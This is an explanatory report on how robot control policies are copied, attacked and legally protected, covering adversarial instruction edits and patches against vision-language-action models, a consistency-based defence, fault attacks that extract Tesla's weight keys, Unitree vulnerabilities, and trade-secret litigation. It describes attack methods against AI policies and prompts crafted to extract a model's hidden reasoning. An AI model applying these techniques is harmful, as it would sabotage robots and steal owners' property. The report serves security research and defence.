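
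An attacker can also make a robot fail by changing its instructions, which requires neither an image nor the model's weights. In *SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a language model learns to make small edits to the instructions, such as replacing a word or adding a clause, and receives a reward when the simulated robot then fails. It trained only against π0.5, but its edits also worked on five other VLAs. Across all six, the average task success rate fell from 93.9% to 73.3%, with edits of about 13 characters. The rate fell by 17 percentage points on π0.5 and by an average of 21 on the other five, so the edits seem to exploit a weakness that VLAs share. Each model's result rests on only 60 attempts.

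In some of these failures, the robot may have correctly followed the altered instruction. The success rate fell by 49 percentage points on the Goal tasks but by only 9 to 16 on the other groups. The Goal tasks share a scene and differ mainly in what the robot has to do there, so changing a word can turn one task into another, and a robot that did the new task would be counted as failing. The attack also assumes that the attacker can alter the robot's instructions. Such an attacker could order something harmful instead, unless a person or a filter checks the wording.

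### What full access adds

Making a robot fail is easier than making it go where the attacker wants. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) used full white-box access to steer diffusion policies. For each policy, they computed a small set of patches, one for each direction of movement. A human operator then watched the robot and switched between patches to move it in the direction they chose.

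The operators, four of the researchers, guided the robot to a target of their choice in all 40 trials of each of four tasks. The three simulated tasks were pushing a block, flying a delivery drone and moving through a building. In the fourth, a small wheeled robot drove through a real room. In the simulated building, the patches shifted the planned movement in the intended direction on only 66% to 70% of test images. This was enough because the operator could correct each error as it appeared. A more conventional attack, designed to reproduce the policy's own response to a shifted goal, failed in all 160 trials. The policies had learned to pursue one fixed goal, so they had no useful response to a shifted one that the attack could reproduce.

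Even on the physical robot, the researchers inserted the patches digitally into the camera stream, where they covered a quarter of the image. This shows what an intruder in the robot's software could do, rather than what someone could do by holding up printed cards. An intruder with that access might also be able to command the motors directly. Yin and colleagues did not test the attack without the weights, so the experiment doesn't show that the weights are necessary. DURA also aims for a chosen action, such as standing still or moving forward, and can do so using only outputs.

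The VLA experiments suggest that a saboteur who only wants to make a robot fail doesn't need a stolen copy if the robot's policy was tuned from a public model, because the published base model is a good enough substitute. A copy, or better still the exact weights, would be more useful against a proprietary model that resembles no public one and whose owner limits or monitors queries. None of these studies built a patch using a copy extracted from the victim, so it is unknown how such a patch would compare with the alternatives.

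They also provide little information about walking policies, which usually have no camera input and are not built on a widely used base model. An attacker who wants to calculate false joint readings for a particular walking robot can't download a related policy, as an attacker on OpenVLA-OFT can. A copy may be much more valuable in this case, but the evidence for that still comes mainly from CartPole.

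### A defence that checks the camera against the joints

An owner can't prevent attackers from studying public models, but may be able to recognise the patches they make. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* proposes a check based on the same weakness that Fu and colleagues exploit. Patches that transfer tend to confuse a VLA about where its own arm is, but the joint sensors still measure the arm's true position.

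The defence uses the joint readings, the known shape of the robot and the camera's calibration to calculate which parts of the image should show the robot. It then examines the VLA's internal features to see which parts look like a robot to the network, and measures the disagreement:

D = √(Σ πₖdₖ²)

The defence divides the image into small squares. For square k, πₖ is its share of the total robot-likeness and dₖ is its distance from the nearest square where the robot should be. If 2% of the robot-likeness lies eight squares away and the rest is in the right place, D is about 1.1. If a patch raises the misplaced share to 40% at the same distance, D rises to about 5.1. When D exceeds a threshold, the defence finds the squares that contribute most to D and makes the network ignore them, one group at a time, until D falls or the defence reaches a limit.

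The researchers tested the check on OpenVLA and π0 against seven kinds of patch, including those of Lu and colleagues and Fu and colleagues. They report that it detects the attacks accurately, outperforms earlier detectors, substantially restores task success and also works on a real robot arm. The check needs no retraining or examples of attacks. They also tried two attacks designed to evade it, one by leaving the robot's features intact and the other by keeping D low. These constraints made both attacks less harmful, which is encouraging because a thief with the exact weights could calculate such attacks offline.

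The defence needs joint readings that the attacker hasn't falsified and a camera that hasn't moved out of place. It would not catch Wu and colleagues' instruction edits, because they leave the image unchanged. DURA would be a useful further test, since it is not among the seven patches and doesn't have to disguise anything as an arm.

### What a policy reveals about its training

A copied policy can also expose information about the place or the data it was trained on. In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to infer floor plans from policies that had learned to navigate simulated buildings with a laser distance sensor. A policy trained in one building learns behaviour suited to that building, such as turning before a particular wall. An attacker can therefore search for a floor plan in which the policy's behaviour would make sense, or train policies on several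 candidate plans and find the one that behaves most like the policy under attack.

The attack's average recovery rate was 95.83% for policies trained with policy gradients, one family of algorithms. The buildings were small grid worlds, far simpler than a real factory, and a policy trained in thousands of varied simulated buildings is much less likely to retain the layout of any one of them. The result is more relevant to a robot that keeps learning at a customer's site, because someone who captured it might learn something about the site's layout even if the robot stored no map. A functional copy could leak the same information, since the attack relies on how the policy behaves.

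A second kind of leak reveals whether a given recording was in the training data. The test for this, called membership inference, usually compares the model's predictions with what happened in the recording. A network often fits examples it has trained on slightly better than similar new ones, so an unusually small error suggests that it trained on the recording. Tuning may make the test easier, because a developer with only 100 demonstrations of a task trains the network on each of them many times.

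A thief might use the test to find out whose homes or factories appear in the training data, while a company that suspects a rival of using its recordings could test the rival's model. In both cases the result is a probability, and it can mislead when few of the candidates were used in training. Suppose a test recognises 80% of training recordings and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If one candidate in 100 was in the training data, only about 7% of the flagged recordings came from it.

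An exact copy of the weights is probably better than a functional copy for identifying the recordings used to train the original. The thief trains a functional copy on the original's actions, not on those recordings, so it may not reproduce the small differences in error that show which recordings were used.

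## What examinations of shipped robots and vehicles have recovered

An exact copy of a policy can only be made from the policy file, and a robot that runs its policy on board ships with that file. Security researchers have taken several such products apart, usually to look for privacy leaks or ways an intruder could take control. They recovered program code, user data and encryption keys, but none of the examinations below ended with a recovered policy running on another machine. The closest case is Tesla's driver-assistance computer, from which researchers say they can extract the key that encrypts the weights.

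### How a maker can protect the file

Suppose the patrol robot's maker wants to keep customers from copying its policy. It can combine four protections, each of which leaves a gap.

| Protection | What it does | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Signed start-up code | Each program checks the maker's digital signature on the next one before starting it, beginning with code built into the chip | A signature shows who made a program but doesn't hide its contents |
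| Encrypted storage | Anyone who removes the memory chip finds only scrambled data | Programs on the running robot see the files unscrambled |
| Keys in a separate secure processor | The main computer can request decryption but never receives the keys | An intruder on the main computer can make the same requests |
| Weights decrypted only inside the AI chip | Even the main computer can't read the weights | The key still has to reach the AI chip, and the policy's inputs and outputs remain visible |

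The protections also depend on each other. Someone who gets past the start-up check can run their own program on the main computer. Encrypted storage then no longer protects the files, because the robot decrypts them for any running program.

A robot must be able to start without a network connection, so it has to contain everything needed to decrypt its policy. Its owner therefore has both the encrypted file and the key, and can work on them in private for years. An online service can block an account after several wrong passwords, but a chip that has just restarted often has no record of earlier attempts. The owner can also mount a fault attack, which disturbs a chip electrically so that it makes a mistake, such as accepting a program it should have rejected.

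Giving every robot its own key protects customers from intruders, because a key taken from one robot can't unlock the others. It does less to prevent theft of the policy, which is the same in all the robots, so a thief needs to open only one.

### Tesla's Autopilot computer and the Nvidia chip inside older versions

The older Autopilot computers had little of this protection. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Model S with 2018 software and an Nvidia-based computer. The researchers had full control of the computer, found its system software unencrypted and could read the layout of its neural networks. These networks only interpreted camera images. Separate code, mostly strategy rules, decided how to drive, so a copy of the networks would not have been a complete control policy.

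The researchers had the files but still treated the networks as a black box. Tesla had converted the calculations to a faster 8-bit form and compiled some of its own layers into hard-to-read instructions for the graphics chip. The researchers could run a network on the car's computer and see its output, but they couldn't calculate gradients. They tried attacks that train a substitute network, a form of query-based copying, but each test took at least a second and the attacks were too slow. At one query a second, the 5 million queries that Stealthy Imitation needed to copy the simulated Hopper would take 58 days.

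The researchers used a search method that needs neither gradients nor a copy of the network. They started with 50 random noise patterns and adjusted them over repeated trials until one raised the network's score for rain from 0.01 to 0.82, which started the wipers. They also found that a few small stickers on the road could lead a car in Autosteer mode into the oncoming lane. Placing the stickers requires no access to the car. Tesla fixed the flaws the researchers had used to break in. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla considered the sticker attack unrealistic because it expects drivers to take over if the car fails to recognise a lane.

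An owner could also defeat the start-up protection of the Nvidia chip used in Autopilot. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, 2021) carried out a fault attack on this chip, the Tegra X2, which Mercedes-Benz also used in its infotainment system. They bypassed the whole start-up check and recovered start-up firmware and the keys for decrypting later stages. They targeted the chip itself and do not mention recovering any network weights. But whoever controls start-up can read whatever the main processor can read, including any weights that the maker has not protected separately. The result does not show that other Nvidia chips, including those in current robots, have the same weakness.

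Tesla switched to its own chips in 2019 and encrypted the storage. In December 2023 a team from TU Berlin presented a fault attack on this newer computer, which Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) identifies as Hardware 3 (HW3). According to the talk's announcement, CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the team gained full control of the system and was able to extract arbitrary code and user data. The team also recovered several keys, including one unique to the computer that identifies it to Tesla's servers. The announcement lists the machine-learning models among the things the computer's security protects from competitors, but does not say that the team recovered them.

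Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, in *Glitching AP4*, later repeated the attack on the next version, HW4, and worked out how Tesla protects the weights:

1. The Autopilot computer downloads the weights in encrypted form.
2. Tesla's server sends the key for the weights in a signed message, which it encrypts for that computer.
3. A safety processor in the car checks the signature and decrypts the key. The computer then encrypts the key again, with another key that is built into the chip, and stores it.
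4. When the car needs the network, the computer loads the encrypted weights into protected memory in the AI processor and decrypts them there. The readable weights never leave that memory.

This design is much stronger than encrypted storage alone, because a program that controls the main computer still can't read the weights. Its weak point is the third step, when the decrypted key passes through the safety processor's ordinary memory. Kühnapfel and colleagues list the weight key among the things an attacker can extract, while the keys built into the chip seem to be safe. They recommend keeping every such key in a key slot, a hardware compartment whose contents the chip can use but software can't read.

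Kühnapfel and colleagues warn that their attack threatens Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights". Anyone with the key and the encrypted file should be able to decrypt the weights, but the team's slides show no decrypted weights and no copy of the network running elsewhere. A cloner would also need software to run the copy, and would have to either obtain the AI processor Tesla designed or convert the network for a different one.

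The attack on HW4 rarely succeeds on any one attempt, but this hardly matters. It worked 292 times in 60,083 attempts, or about once in 206. If each attempt is independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 1/206)ⁿ

which exceeds 99% after 1,000 attempts. The team measured the rate on only one chip, so others may be harder or easier to attack. HW4 required more work on the circuit board than HW3, but the attack was largely the same, and the team found no new defences against it. A software update can't easily remove a weakness in how a chip responds to electrical disturbance, so cars already on the road may keep it for life. The team nonetheless expects it to become harder for outsiders to examine these systems.

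### Unitree's robots

The most detailed published examinations of a walking robot are of Unitree's G1 humanoid. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a production G1 and extracted its complete file system. Unitree had encrypted the settings files that control which programs start with its own two-layer scheme. Mayoral-Vilches removed the outer layer, which uses the same key on every G1. The inner layer depends on the individual robot's identity, and more than 500 attempts to reconstruct it failed. In *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter account of the work, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) suggest that a computer could find the inner layer's starting value by trying every possibility, but they had not completed such a search.

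This encryption protected settings, so its partial failure is weak evidence about the safety of the weights. A separate program controls the G1's movements, and the shorter account does not report any weights from it. A complete file system would normally include that program and any weights stored with it, so the examiners may have had the policy without looking for it. In February 2026 the anonymous hobbyist notes *open questions* still listed the motion program as unanalysed and said that nobody had publicly documented replacing it. The notes are a weak source, but they suggest that someone with full control of a robot doesn't immediately understand its policy.

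Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot security company, gave the G1's security a B+ and called its design probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot so far. If he is right, other robots' files may be even easier for an owner to read. The G1 also uses a standard Rockchip processor, so a cloner would not have to find a substitute for a custom chip like Tesla's.

A flaw in Unitree's update packages may let someone obtain files without opening a robot. According to *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an advisory from Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), Unitree encrypts the packages, but the robot's own update software contains the material needed to derive the key. Someone with that material can unpack a package, change it and repack it, and the robot can't tell the result from a genuine update. The flaw appears to affect all Unitree products as of 26 February 2026, according to its entry in the US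 vulnerability database, NVD, which mentions no fix.

The advisory does not mention whether the packages contain control policies. However, a maker that improves its robots' walking through updates has to send them new weights, and encryption of this kind would leave each new version readable. AHA! suggests that Unitree add digital signatures. These would stop intruders from installing altered software, the advisory's main concern, but would not stop a rival from reading the package. To prevent that, Unitree would have to keep the decryption key out of readable software.

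AHA! did not notify Unitree before publishing, citing the company's past hostility to such reports. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that two earlier researchers, Makris and Finisterre, contacted Unitree in May 2025 about a wireless flaw that gave full control of several models. They went public in September after the company stopped replying. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

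Unitree's handling of reports then improved. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) describes two flaws in the Go2 robot dog and praises the company's security team for prompt, respectful replies. Unitree opened a formal reporting programme in November 2025, and in February 2026 it released an update that addressed one of the flaws. Laflamme expects the other to stay open in the education version because of what that version offers its users.

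Laflamme disclosed two more flaws in August 2026, this time in the education version of the G1. Both give an attacker full control of the computer that runs the robot's motors. Unitree had closed a related gap in its cloud service in July, but SC Media's *two root remote code execution flaws found in unitree g1 edu robot* (2026) found no confirmed fix for the robot's own software at the time of disclosure. According to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), the company had prepared patches for most of the problems by 2 September but had not announced whether any public version included them.

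These fixes protect owners from strangers much more than they protect Unitree from owners, who can refuse an update or go back to older software. Laflamme and a fellow researcher downgraded their own Go2 to a version with a known vulnerability, using tools from an online community of Unitree owners. A maker can block such downgrades, but only on robots that receive the update containing the block.

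Laflamme's work also gives a rough check on the cost of theft. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that it took about three months to find a way to take over the G1. If a specialist costs $200,000 a year, that is $50,000 of labour, which matches the figure assumed earlier for extracting a policy file from a modestly protected computer. Laflamme was looking for ways in that don't require opening the robot, so an owner who can open it might need less time. On the other hand, the $50,000 covers only taking control of the robot, and a thief would still have to find the weights and get them to run. Later attackers can start from the published findings and spend much less.

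### Why the lack of recovered weights proves little

These examinations do not establish that makers protect their weights well. Most of the researchers wanted to show that an intruder could take over the machine or that it sent data to its maker, and they did not need the weights for either. A researcher who did recover a company's weights might keep quiet to avoid a lawsuit, and a thief would have even less reason to report a success.

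The published record is also biased in the other direction, because researchers tend to write up attacks that worked. It contains few accounts of people who spent months on a robot and failed, so it can't be used to calculate how often break-ins succeed.

The choice of products is narrow as well. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A robot leased only to large factories might have excellent protection, or it might have none and never have been examined by outsiders. Tesla's cars are also easy to buy, and they are the only product here in which researchers have described a separate system for encrypting weights.

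### Reading the file compared with querying the robot

A thief can copy a policy exactly by reading its file or approximately by querying it. Duplicating either copy costs almost nothing, so the cost of the first one matters most.

For a policy with one narrow skill, recording may take less effort than breaking into a chip. But recording takes more effort with each added skill, while reading the file takes the same effort however many skills it contains. If a thief needs 100 one-minute recordings per task, as in the tuning example above, and a general-purpose VLA can do 1,000 tasks, the victim's robot would have to work for 69 days without a break, and the thief would have to set up every task.

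Months spent trying to read the weights from a well-protected chip may yield nothing, whereas another day of recording inputs and outputs will usually improve a copy at least slightly. A maker that decrypts weights only inside the AI chip could therefore push thieves towards querying instead. The robot's owner may still be able to record what goes into the chip and what comes out, so this protection would not prevent an approximate copy. But it would keep a cloner from getting a ready-made product and a saboteur from getting an exact replica to practise on.

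If the maker's update closes the way in, someone who reads the robot's files has only the old version until they break in again. Someone who records its behaviour can keep recording after an update, though the old recordings may no longer match the updated robot.

### Captured military drones

Military drones that steer themselves may face the most determined examiners. Jamming can cut a drone's link to its operator or a server, so a drone that has to keep flying without that link needs its weights on board. An enemy who recovers the drone need not worry about lawsuits, but may have only a single wreck to work on. Kühnapfel and colleagues tuned their attack by trial and error on a working computer, which would be difficult with a burnt circuit board. If the drone contains a commercial computer, the examiners can buy the same model and practise on it until their method works before they touch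 the captured one.

A drone's designers can also load the key shortly before take-off into memory that loses its contents when the power fails. A crash that cuts the power would erase the key and leave only encrypted weights. This method would suit few factory robots, and a patrol robot that used it would need a new key every time its battery ran flat.

None of the examinations above involved a captured drone, so they do not show how well such measures work in practice. A public report that lists a captured drone's chips and their manufacturers shows what kind of computer it carried, but is no evidence that anybody recovered the software. A description of the files, the network's layout or the drone's responses to test images would be better evidence. A report that leaves out the software doesn't show that the examiners failed to get it, because a government with a working copy of an enemy's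 policy would have reason to hide this so that the enemy keeps using it.

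## What the law forbids and what disputes have shown

A company that wants to sell robots running a copied policy has to consider the manufacturer's legal claims, which an army that captures an enemy drone can ignore. The company's legal position depends largely on how it made the copy. In both the United States and the European Union, taking the file from an employer or a server is illegal, but taking apart a robot bought on the open market is often legal.

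### Four routes and five kinds of rule

Trade secret law is the main protection for a policy. The US has the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016, and the EU has the Trade Secrets Directive of the same year. Both cover information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights, reward terms and training code can all qualify. The owner also has to show misappropriation. Under the DTSA, this means either disclosing or using a secret without consent, or acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and electronic espionage (U.S. Code, 2021).

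The table gives the likely position for each route to a copy. Several entries are predictions, because courts have not decided the point.

| | Employee takes files | Intruder breaks into a server | Owner reads weights off a purchased robot | Owner imitates the robot by watching or querying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Illegal | Illegal | Usually lawful unless a valid contract forbids it | Watching is lawful; mass querying of a server is open to dispute |
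| Contract | Breaks the confidentiality agreement | Usually no contract to break | Breaks a licence that bans reverse engineering, if it binds this owner | Breaks terms that ban training a competing policy, if they bind this owner |
| Copyright | Covers code; doubtful for weights | Covers code; doubtful for weights | Covers code; doubtful for weights | Unlikely to apply, since the copy has its own code and weights |
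| Anti-circumvention | Rarely applies to someone with a valid login | Can apply if the intruder breaks a lock on protected software | Can apply if the owner breaks such a lock; doubtful if it guards only weights | Doesn't apply to ordinary inputs and outputs |
| Patents | Using a patented method infringes | Using a patented method infringes | Using a patented method infringes | Using a patented method infringes |

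The intruder also commits a computer crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the US and similar laws in Europe. Neither the intruder nor the employee can avoid liability by arguing that an engineer could have learned the same thing from a purchased robot. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* advises prosecutors that only actual reverse engineering is a defence, so they should establish how the defendant got the secret.

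### Why a buyer may take a robot apart

Under the DTSA, it is not improper to learn a trade secret by reverse engineering a product, working the secret out independently or obtaining it in some other lawful way (U.S. Code). The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, has the same list of improper means but lacks this exclusion (FisherBroyles, 2024). The states permit reverse engineering anyway, according to the ABA's *C. Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of a handbook on economic espionage.

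Article 3 of the EU directive has a similar effect. It lets a person lawfully learn a secret by "observation, study, disassembly or testing of a product or object" if the product is available to the public, or if the person possesses it lawfully and has no legally valid duty to limit what they learn.

Trade secret law lets buyers examine what they have bought, and the usual justification is a bargain between inventors and the public. A patent holder can stop everyone from using an invention, but only for about 20 years and only after publishing how it works. A trade secret can last forever and its owner publishes nothing, so the law protects it only against people who obtain it dishonestly. If the law also stopped buyers from examining products, makers would get something like a perpetual patent that no patent office had checked.

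If a rival buys the patrol robot and reads the policy file from its memory, trade secret law alone would probably not stop the rival from using the weights. It might if the rival had stolen the robot or borrowed it under a confidentiality agreement. If any owner could read the file in an afternoon, the maker might even struggle to show that the weights were secret, because US law doesn't protect information that others can readily ascertain by proper means. Encrypting the file therefore helps the maker legally as well as technically, because it is evidence that the maker took reasonable steps to keep the weights secret.

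A maker can try to close the gap with a licence that bans reverse engineering, but courts disagree about the effect of such a ban. Fish & Richardson's *IP Law Essentials* describes a Texas case in which a company under a duty of confidentiality gave a device to somebody else to reverse engineer. The court let the trade secret claim proceed, reasoning that reverse engineering is proper only if nothing, including a contract, prohibits it. A California court held that private parties can't widen the state's definition of improper means by contract. The National Law Review's *Reverse Engineering Software, Without More, Not Trade Secret Misappropriation in California* reports another California case, in which the court dismissed a trade secret claim against the software company Code Rebel. The company had allegedly violated the licence for a competitor's program by reverse engineering it, and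 sold a competing product.

Even in California, the buyer may have broken the contract. But a contract claim is weaker than a trade secret claim because it can normally be brought only against someone who agreed to the terms. Somebody who buys the patrol robot second-hand may never have accepted the licence, and a cloner who gets the weights from the first buyer hasn't signed anything.

The EU's Data Act also affects anyone who imitates a robot from its logs. Since September 2025, it has given users of connected products a right to much of the data that their use generates, which would probably include a robot's joint readings. But it forbids them to use data obtained through this right to develop a competing connected product. The ban would not obviously apply to a rival who records the joints with its own equipment, because that rival doesn't rely on the right.

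### Copyright, locks and patents

Copyright protects the program that loads and runs a policy, but it is doubtful that it protects the weights. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025 that US copyright law requires a human author, and an algorithm sets the weights during training. The maker could argue that its engineers chose the rewards, the network design and the training data, much as a photographer chooses a scene that the camera then records. But the engineers made those choices to keep a robot upright, and copyright doesn't cover methods of operation.

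A cloner who copies the whole file system would infringe the copyright in the code, whether or not copyright also protects the weights. The cloner could avoid this by replacing the code, which may take little effort for a walking policy. The Go2-W network described earlier, for example, has only three hidden layers, so a programmer could quickly write new code to run it. Replacing the software around a VLA would take longer, unless the maker built the VLA on a public model whose code anyone can download.

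Policy extraction avoids most copyright problems because the thief trains new weights. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that copyright does not protect a program's functionality. EU software law also lets a lawful user observe and test how a program works while running it normally, and it voids contract terms that forbid this. These rules would help a rival who studies the patrol robot's software by using it, though a network's weights may not count as a program.

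Anti-circumvention law forbids breaking digital locks, but it depends on copyright. The US rule covers measures that effectively control access to a copyrighted work. If weights are not copyrighted, breaking encryption that guards only the weights may fall outside the rule. But the same lock often guards ordinary software too, and a fault attack on a robot's start-up check would usually expose both. The lock must also be effective. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a US appeals court found that a printer's authentication check did not control access to its program, because the buyer could read the program from the printer's memory. A maker that locks its update packages but leaves the policy readable on the robot could face the same argument. US regulators have exempted good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, which helps researchers who examine Teslas and Unitree robots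 much more than it helps a cloner.

Unlike trade secret law, patent law forbids using a protected control method even if the user invented it independently, so it doesn't matter how a copy was made. But a patent covers what the maker has claimed and published, such as a way of recovering from a stumble, and not a particular set of 194,000 numbers. An ordinary training method applied to a new robot may not qualify for a patent either. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a US appeals court rejected patents that merely applied established machine learning to a new field. Patents on training methods are also hard to enforce, because people can seldom tell from a finished policy which method produced it.

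These gaps help explain why companies rely so heavily on trade secret claims. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attributes the trend to competition for engineers and to the relative lack of other intellectual property protection for AI.

### Whether mass querying is improper

A thief who queries a policy on the maker's server isn't examining a product they own. The maker's best precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a dispute over insurance quotes. A hacker working for Compulife's competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes from a public website. In 2020 a US appeals court held that this scraping could be improper even though each quote was public, because a bot can collect far more than any human visitor. In 2024 the same court upheld a finding of misappropriation.

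By analogy, a maker could argue that each action its server returns is harmless but that millions of them together reveal the secret. The argument is stronger if the thief opened accounts under false names, which is a form of misrepresentation, or got around a request limit. It is also stronger if the thief made up the inputs, as in Stealthy Imitation, because no customer needs to know how a robot would respond to an impossible combination of joint angles.

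The thief can reasonably reply that they paid for these answers as a customer, and that learning how a product works from its outputs is a form of reverse engineering, which the DTSA expressly permits. The comparison with a human visitor is less useful for robots, since one controlled from a server makes over a million queries in an ordinary shift. If the thief only records this traffic, the volume is no evidence of wrongdoing. The maker would have to rely on what the thief did with the recordings, which is mainly a question of contract. Criminal law probably adds little against a customer with a valid account, since the US Supreme Court held in *Van Buren* (2021) that misusing information one is entitled to obtain does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

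The most prominent current accusation concerns a language model. OpenAI alleges that people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI used carefully designed prompts to extract normally hidden reasoning from its models. OpenAI saw up to 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July 2026, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* OpenAI confirmed that Moonshot did not hack its systems or break encryption. The requests on those two days came too late to contribute to Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, released on 16 July, but OpenAI says the campaign began on 1 July.

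Even if a court accepted OpenAI's account, the ruling might not apply to robots. OpenAI accuses the users of extracting something it had tried to conceal, but a server that controls a robot has to send the actions to the robot to make it move.

### Tesla's suit against Proception

The best-documented lawsuit over a humanoid robot concerns an employee, not a purchased product. In June 2025, Tesla sued Jay Li, a former engineer on its Optimus humanoid, and Proception, the company he co-founded. The complaint (Tesla, 2025) alleges that Li downloaded Optimus files onto two personal smartphones in his final weeks at Tesla, that Proception was incorporated less than a week after he left, and that it announced a working robotic hand within five months.

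The alleged secrets fall into eight categories. One is source code for the hand's motion and actuators, which could include control software. Others include engineering drawings, test results, product plans, vendor research and videos of prototypes. The list also includes "models", but it is unclear whether these are neural networks or design files. The case is therefore mainly about know-how and hardware, and the complaint does not allege that anyone ran an Optimus policy on a Proception hand.

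Tesla argued that Proception must have used the files, partly because the startup had progressed so quickly. It called that pace implausible because Optimus had taken more than four years, hundreds of engineers and billions of dollars, according to The Fashion Law's *Tesla Sues Former Employee, Startup for “Stealing” AI Trade Secrets* (2025). The comparison favors Tesla's argument, because Optimus is a whole humanoid and Proception was making hands. Neither Li nor Proception responded to requests for comment at the time, according to *Tesla sues ex-Optimus engineer alleging theft of robotic trade secrets* (Hull, 2025).

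In the most informative ruling, in November 2025, the court refused Tesla's request to bar Proception from shipping products while the case continued. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Denied Injunction in Robotics Startup Trade Secrets Suit* (2025), the court found that Tesla had adequately identified its secrets and would probably suffer irreparable harm, but had not shown that it was likely to prove misappropriation. This was a preliminary assessment of the evidence, so it did not clear Li or Proception.

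The parties then settled, so no court will decide whether Li took the secrets or whether Proception used them. *Ex-Tesla Optimus engineer settles trade secret lawsuit* (Popa, 2026) reported the settlement on 29 June 2026, along with an $11 million investment in Proception. World IP Review's *Tesla settles Proception dispute as robotics tensions rise* followed on 1 July.

### Cases about driving software

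Disputes over self-driving cars also provide evidence about stolen software, with the firmest findings in *Valeo Schalter und Sensoren GmbH v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Valeo, a car-parts supplier, and Nvidia were both working on parking assistance for Mercedes-Benz when a Valeo engineer, Mohammad Moniruzzaman, moved to Nvidia in 2021. Both sides accepted that he had downloaded Valeo source code and had access to it while writing software at Nvidia. In September 2023, a German court convicted him of unlawfully acquiring, using and disclosing Valeo's secrets.

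Valeo discovered the theft largely by luck. Its employees recognised their own source code during a video conference, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025). They could not have recognised a neural network's weights by sight in the same way.

Moniruzzaman's conviction did not establish that Nvidia had done anything wrong. Valeo claimed in its complaint that the stolen secrets had saved Nvidia millions, perhaps hundreds of millions, of dollars. Nvidia replied that it had put him on leave after the police search, dismissed him and removed all his changes from its code. In Germany, one court found that Valeo had not shown that Nvidia had any of Valeo's secrets, and Valeo withdrew a second case after a neutral expert submitted a report.

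In August 2025, the American judge nevertheless ruled that much of the case could go to a jury. Nvidia had not used a clean room, a method in which only engineers who have never seen the secrets write the replacement code. Its parking software had also improved quickly after a string of failures, and parts of its code resembled Valeo's. But the judge rejected the claims over at least two secrets. For one, Valeo offered little more than its expert's reading of emails it had not submitted. For the other, it relied on a second former Valeo engineer at Nvidia, but had no evidence against his sworn statement that he had used no Valeo material there. The companies settled in December 2025, a month before the trial.

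The order also says that a company can be liable for using a secret as a starting point, or to learn which pitfalls to avoid, even if it then makes its own improvements. The result must be substantially derived from the secret. A thief who trains a new network on the outputs of stolen weights could therefore be liable, even though none of the numbers in the new file match those in the old one.

In an earlier case, *WeRide v. Huang*, the self-driving company WeRide accused a former executive of copying its source code for a competitor, AllRide. WeRide had no access to AllRide's code, but its expert testified that nobody could have independently developed the driving skills AllRide demonstrated only ten weeks after the executive left. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the unusual place on the roof that WeRide's code required. The judge granted a preliminary injunction in 2019, and in 2020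 effectively decided the case against the defendants because they had destroyed evidence.

Tesla sued a former Autopilot engineer, Guangzhi Cao, in 2019. Cao admitted copying Autopilot source code to a personal cloud account but denied stealing it, and the two sides settled in 2021.

Criminal convictions in this industry don't always involve the theft of control software. Former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret from the company's self-driving project, a document for tracking the project's progress. He later received a presidential pardon. Waymo's related lawsuit against Uber mainly concerned laser-sensor hardware and ended in 2018 with a settlement that World IP Review puts at $245 million.

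### JoyIn's accusation against OpenAI

JoyIn, a robotics start-up in Suzhou, has accused OpenAI of copying but has not alleged that anyone took a file. On 10 September 2026 its chief executive, Guo Renjie, published an open letter and JoyIn announced Aether, a model that controls humanoids. The letter called OpenAI's work "a direct distillation of us", in a translation quoted in *JoyIn accuses OpenAI of copying its ideas and website* (Constantin, 2026).

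The reported accusations concern ideas about self-improving AI and technical architecture, the concept of an alien intelligence, and the design of a website. Despite the word "distillation", they are not about training a model on another's outputs. *Une start-up chinoise accuse OpenAI d'avoir copié son modèle pour robots humanoïdes* (Loupia, 2026) says in its headline that JoyIn accuses OpenAI of copying its robot model, but the letter, as reported, does not allege that OpenAI obtained Aether's weights or queried Aether to train a copy.

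JoyIn's evidence is its own list of more than ten similarities, according to 凤凰网科技's *一家中国初创企业三问OpenAI，官网、概念、理念怎么都撞了？* (2026). Guo presented the alien framework in Silicon Valley on 16 August, and OpenAI's chief scientist published an essay, "An Alien Mind", on 6 September. JoyIn also says that its website went live at the end of July, more than two months before OpenAI launched its page for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but those dates are only about five weeks apart.

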